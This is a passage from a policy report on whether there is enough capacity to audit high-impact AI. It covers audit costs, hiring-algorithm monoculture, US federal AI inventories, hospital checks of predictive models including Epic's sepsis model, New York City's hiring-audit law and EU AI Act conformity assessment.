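This multiplies out to about 20.7 million hours, or about 12,900 people working full time, before any savings for companies that already follow a security standard. The whole British AI assurance market employs about 12,500 people. The regulator expected most of the smaller companies to use their own staff, which is one reason it could consider such a large number.

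Even these costs may be too low. CMC (2024), in comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the hourly rates looked low given recent increases in accounting fees, and that raising them by 30% would add over $1 billion to the total. Businesses have an interest in high estimates of regulatory costs, but it is reasonable to expect fees to rise when thousands of companies start looking for auditors at once. The state finalised the rules in September 2025, and businesses' new obligations began to apply in January 2026 (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*).

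BSI has published prices for third-party assessment under the EU's AI Act, though few organisations offer it yet. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) sets an application fee of €6,535 for a provider with up to ten sites. Assessing the quality management system costs €2,390 a day, and assessing the technical documentation costs €4,356 a day for at least three days. If the quality system took five days (an illustrative number) and the documentation took three, the first year would cost about €34,000, including the application fee and the lowest annual fee of €2,720. BSI was still working towards designation as a notified body when it published these prices.

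A provider can spread that cost over its customers. In the example with 50 products, each has an average of 200 copies in use, so €34,000 comes to about €170 per copy. Even the most basic frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost only $1,500 to $3,000 per copy. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to auditing popular products, but it is a much bigger obstacle for a system that only one council uses.

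### One fault in many places

The more copies of a product a shared audit covers, the less it costs per copy, but the more harm a missed fault can do. If the auditors overlook a fault in a product with 200 copies, it can affect claimants, patients or job applicants at 200 institutions. If each institution had commissioned its own audit, at least one of the 200 teams would very likely have found the fault, though the other institutions would benefit only if they heard about it.

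A second audit can restore some of this protection. Suppose one audit has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, again an illustrative figure. Adding an audit by a different team would reduce the chance of missing it from 40% to 16%, if the teams' mistakes were independent. Auditing all 50 products twice would add only about 13 auditors to the 263. The teams would have to use different methods, because two teams that run the same tests will tend to miss the same faults.

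Local checks have to catch faults that appear only in some places. The best evidence that such faults exist comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

US regulators look for adverse impact by comparing the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. They may have grounds to investigate if one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate, by a statistically significant margin. Across all the pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse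 impact against Black applicants in about 10.6% of the positions with enough data. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

An auditor who pooled the vendor's data would have missed this, and New York City's guidance on hiring tools appears to tell auditors to pool it. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately. The extra calculations are easy for a computer, but the data are limited. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers left out any position where fewer than 30 had. A small employer might have too few applicants for a local check to reveal anything, leaving the vendor's data for similar positions elsewhere as the only evidence.

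Shared products can also harm people in ways no single employer can see. The researchers found 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one could apply to a competitor and be screened by the same model again. Even applicants who faced different models had their game results reused for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

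For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections were no more clustered than chance would predict. The comparison is suggestive, but the two datasets cover different jobs and countries, and nobody knows whether the people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the ethical objection to everyone using one algorithm also requires a feasible, low-cost alternative that reduces the exclusion and does not merely shift it onto other people.

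An audit of either the vendor or a single employer would miss these repeated rejections. Finding them requires linking each person's results across employers, which usually only the vendor can do. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to get this data, and that legislators consider giving researchers a right to access it.

One advantage of shared products is that a vendor can correct a fault for every customer, but this depends on customers reporting what they find. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that four large federal buyers of AI did not systematically collect lessons from their purchases, so they were missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on testing and data rights. All four agreed to change their policies. Until they do, a second agency that buys the same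 product may have to negotiate for test access again.

### Who could do the work

The US federal government is a useful test of whether there are enough reviewers and auditors, because it publishes figures on both its AI systems and its job advertisements. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories. At the illustrative 200 hours each, 56 full-time auditors could cover all 445 in a year, and at 1,000 hours each, 278 could. The true need is larger, because the inventories leave out the Department of Defense and some intelligence agencies, and agencies decide for themselves what counts as high-impact, but it is still small for an employer of that size.

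AI hiring has also been limited. Since 2016 the government has posted more than 56,000 technical job listings, and only about 1,600, just under 3%, mention AI. AI listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, around 8% of that year's technical listings. Hiring then fell. Between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report, Brookings counted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Some specialists hired during the earlier surge were still on probation when the government cut its workforce in 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. It is unclear how many left.

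Not every job listing leads to a hire, and most people with AI skills are not auditors. Agencies also want the same people to build and buy AI, which tends to interest ministers and managers more than checking it does. Contractors are involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies reported a developer, so much of the knowledge of how these systems work is outside government. That makes shared audits of vendors' products attractive, though Brookings does not report how many distinct products there are.

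Outside government, many of the people who now audit AI are not independent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify who should do the auditing. Verma and colleagues report that AI auditors lack adequate tools, agreed measures and training programmes, whereas third-party auditors in US aviation certification must complete set training. Counting everyone who calls themselves an AI auditor would therefore overstate the supply of independent, trained auditors.

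When there are too few qualified people, the easiest response is to do less in each audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sensibly proposes that auditors report the time and resources an audit required, which would let readers tell a 13-hour audit from a 200-hour one. It also proposes that if a shortage led to fewer tests, the auditor should limit the conclusion to what those tests covered.

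### Figures that would settle the question

Whether capacity is the limit depends on numbers that hardly anyone collects. California's regulator could not find out how many businesses use automated technology for the decisions its rules cover, so it estimated the costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of the businesses under its privacy law, or anywhere from 13,082 to 52,326 of them. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for public reports, at least every quarter, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. For high-impact AI in general, the most useful figures would be:

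- the number of high-impact systems in use, how many distinct products they come from, and how heavily institutions have altered them;
- the hours that a product audit and a local check take, together with the share of deliberately planted faults that auditors find in that time;
- how often two teams reach the same conclusion from the same evidence;
- how often a system changes enough to need another check;
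- the number of people who have passed a test of competence, and the hours they actually spend on audits.

The hours needed for a local check should be measured first, because the estimate depends most on them and a trial at a few dozen institutions could measure them within months. Waiting times and fees would help to interpret the other figures. If institutions wait a year for an auditor and fees keep rising, there are too few auditors. If qualified auditors have no work while systems go unchecked, institutions are not asking for audits or vendors are refusing access, and training more auditors would not help.

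## What agencies, hospitals and employers have done in practice

There are records of whether institutions do local checks, but nobody has measured how long a check takes. White House memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to check their high-impact AI. Hospitals mostly decide for themselves. Employers in New York City need an independent audit before they use certain hiring tools, and the city can fine those that skip the audit.

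### What the federal inventories contain

Agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories. Brookings counts 41 agencies and reports 69% growth since 2024, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 56 agencies and reports 105% growth. Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas the Brookings growth rate implies about 2,130, so Government Executive probably used an earlier, less complete count. Neither source explains why the numbers of agencies differ.

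Part of the growth came from a change in reporting. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, and the agency told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it had started to include research and development projects, with no major change in how it used AI. The other agencies together still added about 1,000 uses.

Agencies labelled 445 of their reported AI uses high-impact, and 215 of those belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest inventory, with 447 uses, but labelled very few of them high-impact. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies five.

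Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risks. An entry with one blank field counts the same as a blank entry, so the figure doesn't show how much information was missing.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

After the deadline for applying the minimum practices passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with their inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

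| What happened | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that they had complied, with no gap that FedScoop noted | Labor, VA |
| Published an inventory that still showed gaps | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Removed the high-impact label from some uses | Energy, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Retired some high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage | VA, State |
| Identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
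| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Published no update and did not reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

The VA had by far the most to do, filling in nine risk-management fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four uses or returned them to the pre-deployment stage, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Labor Department had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents. The department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short.

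The VA's update is hard to reconcile with the Brookings figure. If the VA's 90 entries were complete and still made up less than 15% of deployed high-impact uses, there would be more than 600 such uses, but agencies reported only 445 high-impact uses in total, deployed or not. Either Brookings used entries that predated the VA's update, or it judged some of the VA's answers incomplete. The 85% figure therefore best describes the inventories around the deadline, and they may have improved soon afterwards.

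A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but according to the inventory, NASA was still developing its monitoring and had not completed an independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but their entries gave no information about appeals.

The agencies that published nothing matter most, because they include the main law enforcement departments. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search a database for biometric matches. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days by then. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse, saying everyone knew the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said agencies had been working on similar requirements since March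 2024, when the previous administration issued them.

Hardly any agency used a waiver, the official way to be excused from the requirements. FedScoop found one in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, but it also classified the tool as not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary. An agency can avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that they do not apply.

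### How "principal basis" keeps uses out

The "principal basis" test in M-25-21 is harder to meet than the test in the 2024 policy, which covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across 2024 and 2025. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. The 32 included software that helps FBI field offices triage threats, and nine were Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 removals by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

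The 2025 inventories also have a new category for uses that the memorandum presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not. FedScoop counts 110 of these, or about one for every four uses still labeled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that many agencies again cited "principal basis", and called the definition extremely narrow. Friedler, who had worked on the 2024 policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis when a person also takes part in the decision, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

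Some of the exclusions look reasonable. The Department of Energy removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the memorandum's drafters probably didn't have general office assistants in mind. Threat triage is a harder case because even if FBI agents make every decision about whom to investigate, they may never consider a tip that software has ranked last.

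Readers cannot tell from the published data which of the 110 exclusions were right. Agencies state a reason, but they do not have to show how often the decision would have been different without the AI.

### How many hospitals check their models

Hospitals are a useful comparison because many of them adopted predictive models before anyone told them how to check the models. A 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals gave the first large national picture. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% used predictive models, mostly to identify patients whose condition might get worse. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias. MedTech Dive gives 1,696 hospitals as the base for these two percentages.

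ONC, the US government's health IT office, has since published figures for 2024 from the same annual survey. About half of the hospitals that received it replied.

| Share of hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
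| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored or re-evaluated at least some models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored or re-evaluated all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

So the hospitals that already did some checking extended it to more of their models, while few others started. The national averages also don't show the large difference between independent hospitals and those in a system, meaning a group under common ownership or management.

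| Checked all or most models | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2023 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| For bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| After launch | Not asked | 38% | Not asked | 62% |

In one year, the gap between hospitals in systems and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points for accuracy checks and from 16 to 31 points for bias checks. Almost all of the national improvement came from hospitals in systems. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive AI (37% against 86% in 2024), which limits the number of patients their unchecked models can affect.

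Money and expertise explain part of the gap. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally. Paige Nong, who led the study of the 2023 data, says poorer hospitals tend to buy products off the shelf, which may not suit their patients. The hospitals with the most reason to test a model are therefore the least likely to do so. In a smaller survey of 182 hospital leaders, small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large health systems, according to Advisory Board (2025). Black Book Research's press release about the same survey, *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), reports that only 22% of hospitals were highly confident that they could give a regulator or payer a complete, auditable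 explanation of their AI within 30 days. The survey is market research, so its exact percentages deserve less weight than the government's.

All these figures come from a form that one person at each hospital filled in. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked them for bias. The survey has no question about what a check consisted of or what it found. An evaluation also counts if it used data from "your hospital or health system", so 20 hospitals in one system could all answer yes because of a single test at the main hospital.

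### Generative AI arrived before the next figures

Hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 2024 survey asked only about generative AI built into the electronic health record. On that narrower definition, use rose from 31.5% to 61%, nearly doubling in a year. The most common use is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes.

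The study has no figures on local evaluation, so the latest national figures on it date from before most hospitals had generative AI. The checks hospitals use for predictive models may not work for generative AI. A hospital can count how many of a model's sepsis warnings were right, but drafted notes can be wrong in many ways, and somebody has to compare them with what the patient said.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that in 2024 about a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) on most of their models. Of these hospitals, 28% already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to use it within a year. Hospitals that did all the checks were thus more likely to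 adopt generative AI, but a substantial minority of early users had little practice in checking models.

The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking about AI again in this year's survey. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey in which 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment to test it in.

### The Epic sepsis model

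The best-known example of what local evaluation can find comes from a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it to warn staff about patients at risk.

Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve, or AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 27,697 of their own hospital's patients and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false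 alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. A hospital that read only Epic's figure would not have known that it was based on a different definition of sepsis from the researchers'.

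Later studies found that the model's performance varied by hospital. Across nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is a reason for caution about the survey answers above, since a test at one hospital could have badly misled the other eight.

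The problem extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's tools.

| Epic model | Epic's own AUROC | Pooled outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
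| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The deterioration model performed almost exactly as well as Epic had reported. Since some vendor claims are accurate, a hospital has to find out which of its models perform worse than reported.

### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Version 1 counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so it could warn doctors about patients they were already treating.

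Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems while version 1 ran silently. Version 2 was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. But large differences between sites remained. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

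False alarms also remained common. At the setting that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. When only the next 12 hours were considered, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, the researchers had to exclude up to 30% of a site's sepsis cases, for which the model could not have given a reliable warning.

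The study shows that outside criticism and a redesign can produce a much better product. But all four systems had trained the model on their own data first, so the study cannot show how it performs at a hospital that skips this step. It also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

The improvement has spread slowly. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. That was four years after the Michigan study and almost three after version 2 came out. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results for version 1 ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, so some of the organisations still using it may have tested it and found that it suited their patients, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

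Local training makes audits harder to share. If each organisation's version 2 has learned from different patients, a single audit of Epic's product can examine how Epic builds and trains the model, but not how accurate the resulting model is in any particular hospital. The local check then has to cover even more.

### Help for hospitals that cannot test alone

A small hospital may be unable to run a useful test even if it has the money. Suppose it has 1,500 emergency visits and admissions a year, and 2% of them, or 30 cases, involve sepsis. If the model catches 18 of those cases, the hospital can conclude only that the true hit rate is probably between 42% and 78%. To learn much more, it would need data from several years or several similar hospitals.

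Wong and colleagues offer a workable model for sharing. The four health systems agreed on one definition of sepsis and one method, each ran the analysis on its own records, and they pooled the results without exchanging patient data. Ten rural hospitals could do the same with a single statistician. They would also have to report each hospital's results separately, in case one hospital differed from the rest.

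Richwine and colleagues describe two promising sources of this kind of support. The Health AI Partnership develops guidance for health care organisations and works with a network of practice sites, and a federal programme for rural health may pay for AI skills. They do not yet have evidence that either has led to more testing.

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that is producing playbooks to go with it. In June 2026 the Commission added a voluntary AI certification, described in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026). Hospitals take accreditation seriously because it can qualify them for payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The AI certification does not, so the first hospitals to apply will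 probably be those that already check their models. Making local evaluation part of ordinary accreditation would reach the others, but hospitals that cannot afford it would struggle unless shared testing was set up first.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City took the opposite approach and made an outside audit compulsory. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions, if they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer that uses such a tool must:

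- have an independent auditor examine it for bias no more than a year before using it;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

The audit consists mostly of calculating and comparing selection rates, as US regulators do when they test for adverse impact, but for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer has to publish the resulting ratios, but this law does not require it to explain them or stop using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so publishing a low ratio could lead to a lawsuit. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation.

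About six months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, as an applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study does not show how many of the 373 employers broke the law. An employer has nothing to publish if it uses no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the law. The city's rules leave a lot of room for that decision, because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a résumé and an interview can argue that none of these applies. An outsider cannot tell any of these employers from one that is ignoring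 the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

The published audits may also be an unusually favourable selection. Nearly all the ratios in them were above the regulators' four-fifths threshold. The tools may treat groups that equally, but an employer that saw a bad result could drop the tool or get legal advice that it was out of scope, and in either case the public would not see the result.

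The city could have asked employers directly, but a state audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller's office, 2025), shows that it did little. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and it had received two about hiring tools in about two years. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who get no notice don't know they have anything to complain about. Those who did try to complain might not have reached the department, since staff on the city's 311 helpline sent 75% of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

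The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors could not prove that each was a violation, but a difference that large makes the department's reviews weak evidence that employers obey the law.

### Mandate, publicity, penalties and resources

| | Federal agencies | Hospitals | New York City employers |
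|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | Mostly voluntary guidance on local testing | Yearly independent bias audit for covered tools |
| **Who decides what is covered** | The agency | The hospital | The employer, subject to enforcement |
| **Publicity** | An entry for each use in a public inventory | National survey totals, with detailed data on sale | Audit summary on the employer's website |
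| **Penalty** | The agency must stop using the AI | No specific penalty for skipping a local test | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |
| **Resources** | Concentrated in a few large agencies | Much greater in hospital systems than in independent hospitals | Audits cost as little as $1,950, but the city has looked for few violations |

Hospitals have the weakest mandate but appear to have the best record, with 71% reporting that they check most of their models for accuracy. They look better partly because they reported on themselves in a survey, whereas students searched for the New York employers' audits and found them for only 18 of 391 employers. If those employers had answered a survey about whether they evaluated their hiring tools, far more than 18 would probably have said yes.

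Part of the difference may be real, though, because hospitals, like banks, have more reason to check for errors that hurt them. False sepsis alarms waste nurses' time on every shift, whereas an employer rarely hears from the good applicants its software rejected. This would also explain why hospitals checked for bias less often than for accuracy.

Comparisons within each group are safer because everyone in it faces the same rules. Hospitals with money and colleagues to share the work check their AI much more than other hospitals do. Among federal agencies, resources explain less of the difference. Justice and Homeland Security are large and experienced but published nothing by the deadline. The VA had the most high-impact uses of any agency and still filled in its forms, evidently because its leaders made it a priority.

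The federal penalty is the most severe on paper, and it had some effect, as agencies withdrew at least five high-impact uses around the deadline. They also relabelled at least three, and employers can avoid the New York law's requirements in the same way. A stricter penalty would probably increase both withdrawals and relabelling, unless someone else reviewed the labels.

### Missing paperwork and missing safeguards

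Most of the figures above don't show whether an institution tested a tool well, because it can test carefully and publish nothing, or fill in every field without having run a useful test.

According to Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one. Officials had believed they had no AI to report, but at least one system qualified. They had kept an internal list in 2024 and could not fully explain why they had not published it, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. The agency finally published an inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses that officials described as far from full implementation. There is no sign that the missing inventories did the public much harm.

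The VA's case is more ambiguous. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA had explained in its 2024 inventory how it was protecting veterans from inappropriate uses, but gave less detail in the 2025 version. Friedler acknowledged that the VA may be taking the same care and writing less about it, but outsiders have less reason to believe that it is.

The inventories of NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are better evidence of missing safeguards, because the agencies reported the gaps themselves. NASA recorded that the independent review had not taken place. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements after the deadline. Some hospitals told ONC that they had not checked most of their models, which is also better evidence, since few people would falsely admit to that.

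Missing paperwork still causes practical problems. If the person who tested a tool leaves and the results are not on file, the next manager cannot tell whether the tool's error rate has gone up, and an auditor would have to redo the testing.

Better data could separate the two problems at modest cost:

- **Federal agencies.** GAO or an inspector general could draw 60 deployed high-impact uses at random and ask for the dated test results, the reviewer's comments and any changes that followed. That would give the share with a real test to within about 13 percentage points. For the 110 uses that agencies ruled out, staff could decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. If their decisions often changed, the output carried more weight than the agency had said.
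- **Hospitals.** The national survey could ask about one widely used model in detail: which version the hospital runs, at what score it sends an alert, what share of cases it caught last year and how many alerts were false. A hospital that has evaluated the model can copy the answers from its report.
- **New York City employers.** Vendors know which employers use their tools. If the city obtained those customer lists, it could compare them with the published audits and ask the remaining employers why they thought the law did not cover them.

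In each case, a second reviewer should recheck some of the same files, as the Comptroller's auditors did with the 32 companies. Without that recheck, the city would still be reporting one case of non-compliance.

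## Whether certification can be ready in time: the EU AI Act

Most of the American institutions in those records started using their tools first and produced evidence later, if at all. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must instead complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system or puts it into service. Providers need technical standards for this assessment, and some also need a notified body to assess them. Both the standards and the arrangements for designating notified bodies are late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules.

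### Who assesses which system

Article 43 of the Act determines who does the conformity assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) trace the assessment routes in detail in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as education, employment and law enforcement | The provider |
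| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | A notified body, unless product law lets a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards do it |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

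Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a listed use, so the company assesses itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for developing, testing and monitoring AI, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It goes through its own technical documentation and judges whether the tool meets the requirements on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
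3. It confirms that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

No outsider has to see the tool before an employer buys it. The CE mark shows only that the provider has declared the tool compliant, though an authority can demand the documentation later.

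Suppose another company makes software that looks for blood clots in lung scans, and it falls in class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices.

1. Medical device law requires a notified body for class IIb, which makes the software high-risk under the AI Act too.
2. The manufacturer chooses a procedure from medical device law. The notified body can assess its quality system and technical documentation, or it can examine a specimen of the product and then verify that later copies match.
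3. In the same assessment, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements. It can ask for more evidence or run tests itself if the documentation leaves doubts.
4. If the software passes, the manufacturer adds a single CE mark, and the notified body comes back for regular audits.

The device therefore gets a much closer examination than the hiring tool, although a biased ranking can keep thousands of people from getting a job. The Act's preamble limits outside assessment of the listed uses "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience is in product safety. The EU avoided a shortage of certifiers for hiring, credit and benefits tools because it doesn't require outside certification for them. For those tools, being ready in time mostly means having standards to follow and authorities to check the results.

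### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a provider must make human oversight effective, but the Act does not specify how many wrong rankings a recruiter should be able to catch. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail. The Commission requests them, and a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC drafts them. After national members comment on and approve a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

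From then on, authorities presume that a system complying with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As the European Commission explains, this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that uses other methods has to show that they are good enough.

A lack of standards also increases demand for notified bodies. A provider of biometric software can assess itself only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. The same condition applies to manufacturers of toys and some boats that could otherwise skip the outside assessment. If the standards are not ready when the rules take effect, and the Commission has not written common specifications instead, all these companies will have to find a notified body at once.

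### One standard for ten areas

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and only one area is finished. Its standard, EN 18286, sets out the quality management system that providers need. The Commission requested it after judging that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, did not match the Act's. The European standards organisations approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026), and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

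The table combines that date with a July 2026 list from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

| Area | Standard or draft | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Gives a presumption of conformity since October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent out for public comment in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
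| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development in July 2026 |
| Data | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

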